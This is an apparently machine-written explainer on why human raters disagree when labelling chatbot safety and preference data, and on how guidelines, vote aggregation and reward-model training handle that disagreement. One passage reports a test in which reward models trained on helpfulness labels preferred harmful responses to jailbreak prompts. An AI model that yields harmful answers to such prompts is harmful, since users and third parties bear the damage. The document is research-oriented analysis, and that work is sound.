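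For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues also fitted models to the majority label within groups defined by age, gender, education and ethnicity. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe.

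The researchers then measured how well each group's distinctive rules explained such differences. Suppose millennials flagged 20 conversations that older raters accepted. If rules found only in the millennials' model flagged 8 of those 20, and rules shared by both models flagged none of the 8, the measure would be 8/20, or 0.4. Distinctive rules generally applied where groups disagreed, although white raters' distinctive rules often restated other groups' rules in another form. The researchers appear to have tested the rules on the same labels they derived them from, which makes the test less demanding.

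Majority labels can also exaggerate the difference between groups. If 52% of millennials and 48% of older raters find a response unsafe, the two groups get opposite labels even though their rates differ by only four percentage points. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the group results to predict what any individual will decide, and they do not claim that belonging to a group causes the difference.

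*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed a larger set of 1,340 conversations, each with 60 to 104 raters from the United States and India. It used multilevel models, which can estimate the effects of several traits together while allowing for differences between raters and between conversations. The effects of ethnicity, gender and age depended on one another and on the content of the conversation, such as how harmful it was. A comparison by age alone can therefore mislead, because an apparent difference between generations might exist only among women, or only in conversations with very harmful content.

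Demographic differences are at best indirect evidence of norms. People of different ages may hold different values, but they may also differ in how well they know chatbots or how they understand a word in the instructions. The tea example could reflect what raters know about medicine rather than how much risk they accept.

A majority vote over all raters can still override a group's view. Oesterling and colleagues found that, for most groups, the group's rules flagged some responses that the overall majority accepted. They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's model, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would protect groups that see a harm the majority misses. But because the added rules can only change a label from safe to unsafe, a group more lenient than the majority would gain nothing, and the strictest group would decide the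 label wherever the guideline is silent.

### Asking raters about their disagreements

Some researchers infer the cause of disagreement from the type of task. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement as noise when raters count how often a name appears in a document. They treat it mostly as signal when the task draws on personal beliefs, as in identifying sexist language, though they recognize that raters also make mistakes on subjective tasks. In their survey, 80 people judged whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, and agreement was low (alpha = 0.21). The definition of "subjective" included claims on which reasonable people would disagree, so participants could have differed because of their values or because they had different ideas of what reasonable people dispute. The survey doesn't separate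 the two.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) is a dataset of Reddit comments in which raters describe what a toxic comment implies and about whom. Three expert raters reviewed their answers on 47 English comments, with access to one another's choices. They corrected their own mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause.

On one question, about the type of claim a comment implied, the three raters had originally agreed on 38% of the comments. They attributed the disagreement to a mistake on 11% and decided on 23% that the different answers were all correct. For example, a comment about the earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and raters had described different implications. On another 15%, they interpreted the comment differently but accepted each other's interpretation as valid. The remaining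 13% or so included a disagreement that they couldn't explain in any of these ways.

Across the main questions, mistakes and compatible answers accounted for much of the apparent disagreement. An analyst who saw only the labels could easily have mistaken it for a clash of values. But Schouten and colleagues reviewed only comments for which the raters had already agreed on whether they were potentially toxic. Agreement on that question was modest in the English data, with a kappa of 0.35, and personal norms would probably matter most there. Raters may also have judged their colleagues' answers generously when they reviewed them together.

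None of these studies measures how often a personal norm decides a label that the guideline left open. The DICES models and the repeated ratings make it likely that many raters apply stable standards of their own, but a stable standard may come from misreading the guideline or guessing what the client wants. A developer could investigate this by fitting a rule to a rater's labels and asking the rater about it. Suppose the rule is that changing the subject is unsafe. A rater who believes the guideline says so has misread it, and should label differently once someone points this out. A rater who says reviewers reject any other label has been guessing what the client wants. But if a rater knows the guideline doesn't cover the case and still thinks the chatbot should have objected, a personal norm is the most plausible explanation. Because people can be wrong about their own reasons, the developer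 should also check whether that norm predicts the rater's labels on new conversations.

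## How much can more detailed guidelines settle?

If raters fill gaps in a guideline with their own norms, habits and guesses, the obvious remedy is to write a guideline with fewer gaps. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive annotation. The guideline sets one standard, and raters apply it whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the developer treats disagreement as information about those views. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate, but they object to datasets whose labels neither reflect a clear range of opinions nor consistently reflect one opinion.

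### Three instructions for the same 200 posts

To compare the two approaches, the researchers recruited 60 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions:

| Group | Question | Guideline | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
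| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed criteria | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The control group's short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or people for belonging to one, but it didn't explain "abusive". Raters in this group agreed no more than those in the descriptive group, who gave their personal opinions, and raters in both groups disagreed about much the same posts. Asking for an objective judgment therefore didn't increase agreement by itself, even with a short definition. With the detailed criteria, two raters disagreed on about 6% of the posts on average, compared with 26% in the descriptive group.

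The effect was large partly because the posts were ones raters were likely to disagree about. Röttger and colleagues sampled only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They also put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement. Most posts in an ordinary dataset would be easier, and raters would agree about many of them without detailed criteria.

The paper doesn't report which posts stayed disputed under the detailed criteria, and the average agreement is consistent with very different patterns. The 20 raters could have split evenly on 24 posts and agreed completely on the other 176, which would suggest that the criteria didn't settle a small group of borderline cases. But a single rater could also have dissented on each of about 126 posts, which would look more like scattered mistakes. The researchers published the labels, so readers can check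 which pattern occurred.

### Why preference pairs may be harder

This experiment doesn't show that detailed guidelines would work as well for preference pairs. Raters answered one yes-or-no question about each post, and posts had at most 140 characters. A preference pair often has two long responses with several differences that the rater has to weigh. Guidelines can define abuse more easily than they can specify how much extra clarity makes up for a small mistake.

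Detail should help most when the choice between two responses depends on one identifiable feature, such as a dead link or the wrong language. The BeaverTails results fit this, since raters agreed more often on the safety labels than on the harmlessness rankings. For the headache pair, a longer guideline would also have to specify how to weigh helpfulness against caution, because adding principles without weighing them can create new conflicts.

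### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) automated the revision of rules about chatbot responses, much as legislatures sometimes amend a statute after courts disagree about it. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open-weight language models then judged whether responses from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the responses. The models disagreed most often, on 94% of responses, about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality".

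The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of readers who think that a response complies, then

disagreement = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when readers split evenly. With twelve readers, a split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41.

For the rewriting experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, stood in for twelve readers by following twelve different instructions for interpreting a rule. One instruction was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, for example, and another was to serve the rule's purpose. He and colleagues chose the five rules on which these readings differed most and had a smaller model propose new wordings. In one version of the method, the smaller model wrote ten candidates per round and a program kept the one with the least disagreement. In the other, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward for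 agreement among the readings and for staying close to the original text:

reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average disagreement) + β × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, from 0 to 1, and β sets how heavily changes count. The researchers then tested the revised rules on 5,000 WildChat scenarios that they hadn't used for the rewriting:

| A response originally had to | After revision it has to | Before | After |
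|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
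| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each revision in the table, a majority found no substantial change in meaning. When the revisions were produced by prompting alone, a majority found no substantial change for only one of the five rules.

The first three revisions in the table nevertheless make the rule weaker. A recipe for bread doesn't discourage or oppose torture, so a literal reader could say it breaks the original rule, and another would call the rule irrelevant. Under the revised rule, the recipe complies. Much of the new agreement may come from ordinary responses like this one. Rewriting a rule so that nearly every response passes is sensible for checking compliance, because it can remove disagreement. But it does little to help a rater choose between the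 responses in a preference pair, since the rule favors neither if both comply.

The last two revisions could even lead readers to agree on an absurd verdict. A bread recipe doesn't prioritize reducing global risks, so every reader might conclude that all recipes break the rule, and the entropy would be just as low. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended.

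Twelve readings by one model also may not represent the range of readers a rule will have. The equality rule often divided the five models, but it was among the most stable when Qwen2.5-32B read it in different ways, with disagreement of at most 0.03. If the researchers had relied on that model alone to find unclear rules, they would have missed the one that caused the most trouble.

### Telling readers how to interpret

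In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the rules unchanged and gave all five models the same instruction for interpreting them, adapted from the canons that judges use to read statutes. With the most effective instruction for each rule, average disagreement fell by a quarter to a third. For the equality rule, it fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when models had to treat anything the rule didn't list as deliberately left out. Telling them to read the same rule narrowly barely reduced disagreement, to 0.79.

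No instruction worked best for every rule. For a rule that a response must "clearly prefer human control", disagreement was 0.64 without an instruction and 0.66 when models had to follow the rule's purpose. Limiting the permitted interpretations can raise disagreement even in principle, although He and colleagues argue that this can happen only if models fail to follow the instruction. If a response complies under ten of twelve interpretations but not under the other two, disagreement is 0.65. Keeping one interpretation from each side raises it to 1.

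Models and people may also need different instructions. Without guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly, based on each rule's purpose. In the experiments by Struchiner and colleagues, people gave more weight to the text. A developer who tests a guideline only on language models could therefore miss cases that human raters would read differently.

### Splitting a verdict into factual questions

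A guideline can also replace one broad judgment with several narrow ones, as BeaverTails did when it split harm into yes-or-no questions. OpenAI researchers took this further in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They had found that human raters relied on personal assumptions when safety instructions lacked detail. For messages about self-harm, some raters preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Detailed instructions would have prevented this, but the researchers also wanted to avoid collecting new human labels whenever their policy changed.

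Their solution was to describe the desired response to each type of request through simple propositions, such as that the response refuses, apologizes or sounds judgmental. A language model estimates whether each proposition is true, and a weighted sum turns the answers into a score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the model's estimate for one proposition, and each w is its weight. In the headache pair, one proposition might be that the response names a drug, and another that it gives a warning. These are easier to check than whether the response is "safe". But the developer still has to decide which propositions matter, and the weights determine whether a warning makes up for naming the drug.

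Factual labels can also lead to a different verdict from the one people would give directly. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) compared raters who identified features in images and texts with a second group who judged whether the same items broke a rule based on those features. For example, the first group labeled whether a dog looked aggressive, while the second judged whether it violated a housing policy against aggressive dogs. The factual labels implied more violations than the second group found. The average gap ranged from around 8% for clothing under a dress code to around 20% for the dogs.

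In Struchiner and colleagues' restaurant experiment, only about half of the participants thought that a guide dog broke the rule against dogs. A developer who asked only whether the customer had brought a dog would record a violation every time. That label is more faithful if the restaurant owner wanted no exceptions, but it leaves out something the verdict should include if the participants' leniency was reasonable. A difference between the answers to the factual question and the participants' verdicts doesn't show which is correct.

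### Naming the rule behind a label

In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had raters record which guideline they applied. The task was to use twelve criteria to decide whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two raters labeled 200 sentences in the usual way. Two others saw the criteria with no mention of the labels and picked the criteria that fit each sentence. The researchers then converted those choices into labels.

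If raters give both a label and a reason, they can choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. Hiding the labels reduces this risk, but it may not work for every guideline. For example, a rater who picks a criterion about inciting violence will probably guess that it leads to an "unsafe" label.

Citing the criteria didn't improve agreement on the labels. In the two halves of the data, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 and 0.62 for the raters who labeled in the usual way, compared with 0.46 and 0.58 for those who chose criteria. With two people per method, the sample is too small to show that citing criteria makes agreement worse. The raters who chose criteria agreed even less on which criteria applied, at 0.29 and 0.39.

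The two raters picked different criteria for 115 sentences but still reached the same final label for 66 of them. On about a third of all the sentences, then, they agreed on the label but not on the reason for it. An ordinary measure of agreement would count these sentences as successes. The raters later discussed their choices and resolved nearly all of the 115 cases, usually by adopting the criteria that one of them had picked.

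The usual labeling method reveals less about such differences. The raters who used it reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on and checking the guideline mainly for difficult sentences. Their criteria may have matched the guideline, since they had trained on it, but we can't tell from their labels. A developer could go further than Ruggeri and colleagues and let raters answer that no guideline applies. This would directly record the cases that raters believe the guideline doesn't cover, although raters might use the option differently.

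### Stating the criterion for one pair

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, gives the example of someone asking why the sky is blue. The better response depends on whether the instruction is to be scientific or to explain it to a five-year-old, so a guideline can settle the choice by specifying which, without a general rule about length. The researchers built a dataset of response pairs in which one stated criterion favors one response and another favors the other. In one pair, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if it is the economic effect on the food industry.

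Without a criterion, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4 Turbo chose the expected response 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the criterion, it did so 90.1% of the time, and people matched the expected answer on 97% of a sample of 100. These results show what a criterion can do under ideal conditions, because GPT-4 Turbo had written the response pairs itself and the researchers had designed them so that the choice had no clear answer without a criterion but was easy with one.

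Added context made much less difference on ordinary preference data. On 1,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the recorded choice rose from 72.0% to 77.1% when it was given a plausible context for each pair of responses. Another model wrote these contexts without being shown which response the person preferred. When that model was shown the preferred response, agreement rose to 85.8%, but a developer can't know the preferred response in advance.

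Pitis and colleagues describe the problem with a mathematical bound. Let D(c) be how much better one response is than the other in the user's true context c, and let E be a reward model's estimate of this. If the model assumes a context g, then

|D(c) − E(g)| ≤ |D(c) − E(c)| + |E(c) − E(g)|

A reward model's error is at most the error it would make given the correct context, plus the change in its estimate caused by using the wrong context. Suppose the user with the headache can't take aspirin, so the response that recommends a doctor is better by 2 points. Given this information, a reward model would estimate 1.5. If it scores the responses for a healthy adult instead, it estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 would remain with the correct context and 2.5 comes from using the wrong one.

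A guideline author can make raters agree by telling them to assume the user is a healthy adult. But that assumption may be wrong, and raters can't check it from the message. Specifying a criterion works better when it is the developer's choice, such as how long answers should be in a product for children.

Raters also have to follow the stated criterion. When researchers told models to prefer bad responses, as examples of what not to do, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts still matched the original preferences in 39% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. The figure for Llama 3 8B Instruct was 70%. These models are from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current LLM judges follow such instructions.

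### Deciding by past cases

A developer can show raters earlier decisions on similar cases instead of writing another rule. In *Case Law Grounding* (2024), Chen and Zhang found that such precedents brought both people's and language models' decisions closer to a community's own judgments in most of the groups they studied. For the sky pair, a developer might record that two sentences are better than three paragraphs for answering a simple factual question. A rater could then apply this to a question about why leaves turn red without needing an exact word limit.

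Recording the rulings developers already give on Slack as precedents makes them available to raters who join later. But raters still have to decide which earlier case is most similar. A message about a bad headache resembles one about a sore muscle if the use of a common painkiller matters most, and one about chest pain if the undiagnosed symptom matters most. The two precedents could favor opposite responses.

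Examples in guidelines can also draw raters' attention toward what the examples contain. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding and found that crowdworkers often repeated patterns from the examples in their instructions. Those patterns were therefore overrepresented in the data, and tests could overestimate how well models had learned the task. These crowdworkers were writing new examples rather than labeling existing ones, so the effect on labels may be smaller. Still, if every example of harmful advice involves medicine, raters may look less carefully for harmful financial advice. Varied examples, including some that fall just outside a rule, should reduce this risk.

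### What additional detail costs

Raters need time to consult a detailed guideline. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study, raters took about 150 minutes to choose criteria for 100 sentences, compared with about 60 minutes for the usual labels. If citing criteria took the same extra time for each preference label, doing so for three labels on each of NVIDIA's 40,476 pairs would add around 1,800 hours of work. At the £16 an hour that Röttger and colleagues paid, that would cost about £29,000. A developer could avoid most of this cost by asking for criteria only on a random sample or on disputed pairs.

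Refining a guideline can also add little accuracy once there is a good first version. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek mark terms such as diseases and chemicals in biomedical texts. They compared the results with existing expert labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly marked terms. On a disease dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with minimal instructions and 0.73 with the original human guideline. Automatic refinement of that guideline raised the score only to 0.76. Across all three models and three datasets, refinement typically added 0.01 to 0.03.

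The refinement process added a rule to correct the most common error found in ten documents. In one case, GPT-5 had missed seven general disease terms, many of them in lists of symptoms. A new rule about such lists reduced the number missed to one, but the revised guideline also caused new errors elsewhere. A larger sample might have produced better rules, and the gains could be greater for a guideline that started out worse. The task also differs from judging preference pairs because experts had already settled the right answers. Adding rules calls for even more caution with preference data, where new errors may go unnoticed because there is no answer key.

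### Agreement on an arbitrary line

High agreement can show that raters read a guideline the same way, but not that the guideline is right. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the raw agreement and kappa for the detailed group imply that about 83% of its labels fell into one of the two categories. By majority vote, earlier raters had labelled 100 of these posts hateful and the other 100 not hateful, so at least a third of the detailed group's labels must contradict the earlier majority. The labels in the other two groups were almost as uneven, so the detailed criteria didn't necessarily cause the change. We can't tell from the detailed group's kappa of 0.78 whether its verdicts were better than the earlier ones.

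In prescriptive annotation, one could define a correct label as the one the guideline requires. That definition is reasonable for checking whether raters did their job, but it doesn't help predict whether a model trained on the labels will treat users well, because raters can apply a bad rule perfectly.

Suppose a guideline settles the sky pair with a rule that raters should prefer answers of no more than 100 words when the question is simple and factual. Raters only have to count, so they will agree almost every time. They will also prefer a 100-word answer to a slightly clearer one of 101 words. The exact limit has no special importance to the person who asked, and the guideline's author could as well have chosen 90 or 120. The rule moves the choice from the rater to the author, who makes it once for all pairs.

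Arbitrary limits can still be useful, just as a fixed speed limit can be better than a general ban on driving too fast. For answer length, consistency may matter more than the exact number. The choice of limit is more serious when it settles a question of values, as a ban on naming any painkiller would in the headache pair, because the raters' agreement then hides the disadvantage to users who wanted a quick answer.

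The best argument for moving the choice to the author is that a written standard lets other people review and challenge the view behind the labels, as Röttger and colleagues point out. Nobody can do this with thousands of private decisions by raters who left no reasons. A developer can also name the people responsible for a guideline, publish it with its revisions, and correct a mistake in one place. If raters recorded which criterion they applied to each item, as in Ruggeri and colleagues' method, the developer could make some corrections without asking them to label anything again. It could change the verdict attached to one criterion and update every item to which raters had applied it.

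These advantages depend on what developers disclose. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of content guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower made public in 2021. Private rules may be consistent, but the users they affect can't challenge them. Publication also doesn't ensure that the people who wrote the guidelines considered a wide range of views. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one standard can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in writing it. They also recommend diverse groups of raters even for prescriptive annotation, because personal bias can persist under explicit rules. They cite a hate speech experiment in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in the labels but didn't eliminate it.

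## What does a trained model learn from borderline labels?

Even a detailed guideline doesn't settle which answer is better in some preference pairs, and developers train on the labels for those pairs along with all the others. Suppose a guideline has no rule on length, and 60% of raters prefer a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue to a three-paragraph one. The label then depends on who rates the pair.

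A single rater drawn at random picks the long answer 40% of the time. If three raters vote, the long answer wins when at least two of them prefer it:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 ≈ 0.35

Using three raters instead of one therefore reduces the chance of a minority label only from 40% to 35%. Five raters reduce it to 32%, and it would take about 65 to reach 5%. Voting works much better on clear pairs. If 95% of the pool prefers one response, a majority vote among three raters picks the other less than 1% of the time.

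### From labels to scores

A reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r is the score of a response:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Let p be the share of labels that favor A, d the gap r_A − r_B, and σ(d) the probability that the formula gives for that gap. The average loss is

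loss = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) equals the share of labels p. The gap d is then ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for the sky pair and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, about seven times as large, for a pair on which 95% of labels agree.

A majority label removes this difference by setting p to 1 for both the close pair and the clear one. The reward model's loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the other training data and limits on training stop the gap from growing.

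A reward model also learns from similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs that offer a short and a long correct answer, and raters are split 60 to 40 on each. One label per pair is then enough to teach the right gap, because about 60% of the labels favor the short answer. Majority votes exaggerate it:

| Label for each pair | Share of labels for the short answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
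| One rater's choice | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | No upper limit |

Paying for more raters but keeping only the majority label can make the reward model more one-sided on open questions. Keeping every rater's label avoids this at no extra cost.

### How training magnifies a small gap

The main model then trains toward high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this training, which implies that

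new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (r_A − r_B))

β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the short answer by 1.5 to the power β. If the model originally wrote short and long answers equally often, it writes the short one 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5, and 98% when β is 10. So a mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed rule for the model.

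Without any penalty, the model always gives the response with the highest score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that such a model can't reflect a lack of consensus. Copying the raters' split would reflect it, but fewer users would get the answer they prefer. If 60% of users prefer the short answer, giving it to everyone satisfies 60%. Giving it to a random 60% and the long answer to the rest satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Always giving the short answer is worse for users who want more detail and don't know to ask for it.

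### Pooled labels as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was and how that person interpreted the instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses.

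The proof extends the calculation for the sky pair. At the best fit, the formula's predicted number of wins for each response must equal its actual number. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted number of wins, so responses with more wins must have higher scores.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people who rank three colors. The same rankings can apply to three answers about a headache: take an aspirin, see a doctor, or take an aspirin and see a doctor if the pain lasts. Two raters rank the combined advice first, aspirin alone second and the referral third. The other three rank the referral first, the combined advice second and aspirin alone third.

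| Answer | Wins against combined advice | Wins against referral | Wins against aspirin alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Referral | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Aspirin alone | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

The combined advice gets the highest score, although three of the five raters prefer the referral. *Jackpot!* calls this kind of result counterintuitive, but it's a reasonable compromise here, since no rater put the combined advice last. The result's dependence on the third answer is harder to defend. Without aspirin alone, which nobody ranked first, the referral would win by three votes to two. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on what else the developer's model generated.

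The result also changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The referral wins both of its votes, so it gets the highest score. The same five raters can teach a model to recommend aspirin or to withhold it, depending on a data-processing step that the guideline doesn't mention.

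Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counting can also reward dishonest labels. If the three supporters of the referral pretended to prefer aspirin alone to the combined advice, the combined advice would drop to four wins and the referral would come first with six. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a political topic might.

These results assume unlimited labels, comparisons among all the responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Most preference datasets contain far fewer comparisons per prompt. With only two responses, the Borda count is each one's share of the votes. Real reward models also have to score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can rank a response below one that every rater likes less, though the proof doesn't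 show how often this happens.

### What a vote leaves out

Comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from wealthy families. The majority would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information makes each of 80 wealthy students one point worse off and each of 20 poorer students ten points better off. The total benefit is 200 points and the total harm is 80, but 80 of the 100 students would vote to leave the information out.

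*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits how large such losses can be. Suppose each person's benefit from a response runs from 0 to 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in benefit multiplied by k. Then

average benefit of the best response / average benefit of the Borda winner ≤ (k/2 × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k))²

The limit is about 1.2 when k is 1 and about 6.4 when k is 5. A larger k means people choose more reliably even when they care only slightly, so their votes reveal less about how much they care.

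For the same reason, one comparison per rater can't distinguish a pair to which all raters are indifferent from a pair on which they have strong but evenly split preferences. Both produce labels that divide 50 to 50. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell such groups of raters apart. A scale that records slight and strong preferences also helps, as long as the developer doesn't reduce it to wins and losses before training.

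Disagreement among raters is less of a problem for a reward model's ranking when it comes from chance than when raters consistently apply different norms. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if random variation affects all responses alike, the model still ranks them by average benefit.

The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. When a reward model is trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness labels and its harmlessness labels, its input doesn't show which task each label came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The researchers note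 that raters who interpret the same instructions differently could create a similar mixture without anyone recording it.

### Reward models on split pairs

Actual reward models are worse at recognizing close calls than the formula suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 new pairs. One of them learned to predict helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2 labels that the researchers had merged across raters. The average gap between its two predicted scores was as follows:

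| How raters had judged the pair | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Mostly saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Had diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Significantly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 |

Some diverging preferences are three-to-one splits among raters, where a fairly large reward gap is appropriate. But the gap was even larger where raters on both sides had significant preferences, at 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every rater's label also failed to separate split pairs from agreed ones.

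Part of the reason may be that a single score can't show whether raters disagreed about a response. A response that half the raters love and half hate can get the same middling score as one that everybody finds mediocre. Reward models also favor one response in pairs where raters don't. Skywork, a larger reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave the response it favored an average 76% chance of winning on MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed.

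Distributional reward models are meant to solve this by predicting a range of scores for each response. One version predicts the average score and the spread. Another predicts how likely raters are to give each rating from 1 to 5 and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the models detected splits. AUROC here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Single-score reward models reached only 0.40 to 0.49. The best distributional model reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, 0.16 higher than the best single-score model there.

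At 0.648, the model still orders the two pairs wrongly about 35% of the time. That is too unreliable to decide automatically which pairs to remove, but it could help a developer choose pairs for more raters to judge. The version that predicts an average and a spread also predicted which response raters prefer about as well as ordinary reward models did, so detecting splits needn't make the scores worse.

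### Do the raters' priorities reach the language model?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* traced priorities among principles from human labels to reward models and then to language models. The researchers ranked the 21 principles for each model, as they had for the human labels, by how often each one prevailed in the model's choices when principles conflicted. They also calculated discretion discrepancy, the share of all pairs of principles that two rankings order differently.

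Suppose raters rank avoiding harm first, referring to experts second and helpfulness third, while a model reverses the last two. The raters and the model order one of the three pairs differently, so the discrepancy is 33%. Identical rankings have a discrepancy of 0%, unrelated rankings about 50%, and reversed rankings 100%.

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train two small language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives each model's discrepancy from the human labels:

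| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 language model, before training | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 language model, after training | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral language model, before training | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral language model, after training | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models came fairly close to the human priorities. The language models ended up slightly further away than they started, but the changes are too small to distinguish from chance, since these models' standard errors range from 4 to 8 percentage points.

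This is good evidence that the reward model learns raters' pooled priorities. It is much weaker evidence that the language models trained with it don't, because the researchers tested them by asking which of two given responses was better. Training with a reward model changes what a language model writes, and a model could learn to write safer answers without changing how it judges answers it didn't write.

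The small language models also seem to have been poor judges. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3 chose the response that the principles opposed in about two-thirds of consensus pairs, which is worse than chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both models were close to chance. The models could decline to choose, and the standard errors suggest that they judged only about 50 to 250 of the roughly 1,190 consensus pairs on HH-RLHF. Mistral's results on HH-RLHF are the most informative because it went against the consensus less than 10% of the time. Its priorities didn't move toward the raters' either.

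### Stances in the model's own answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined what Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models write by asking them 550 questions, on topics such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and were then trained on preference pairs.

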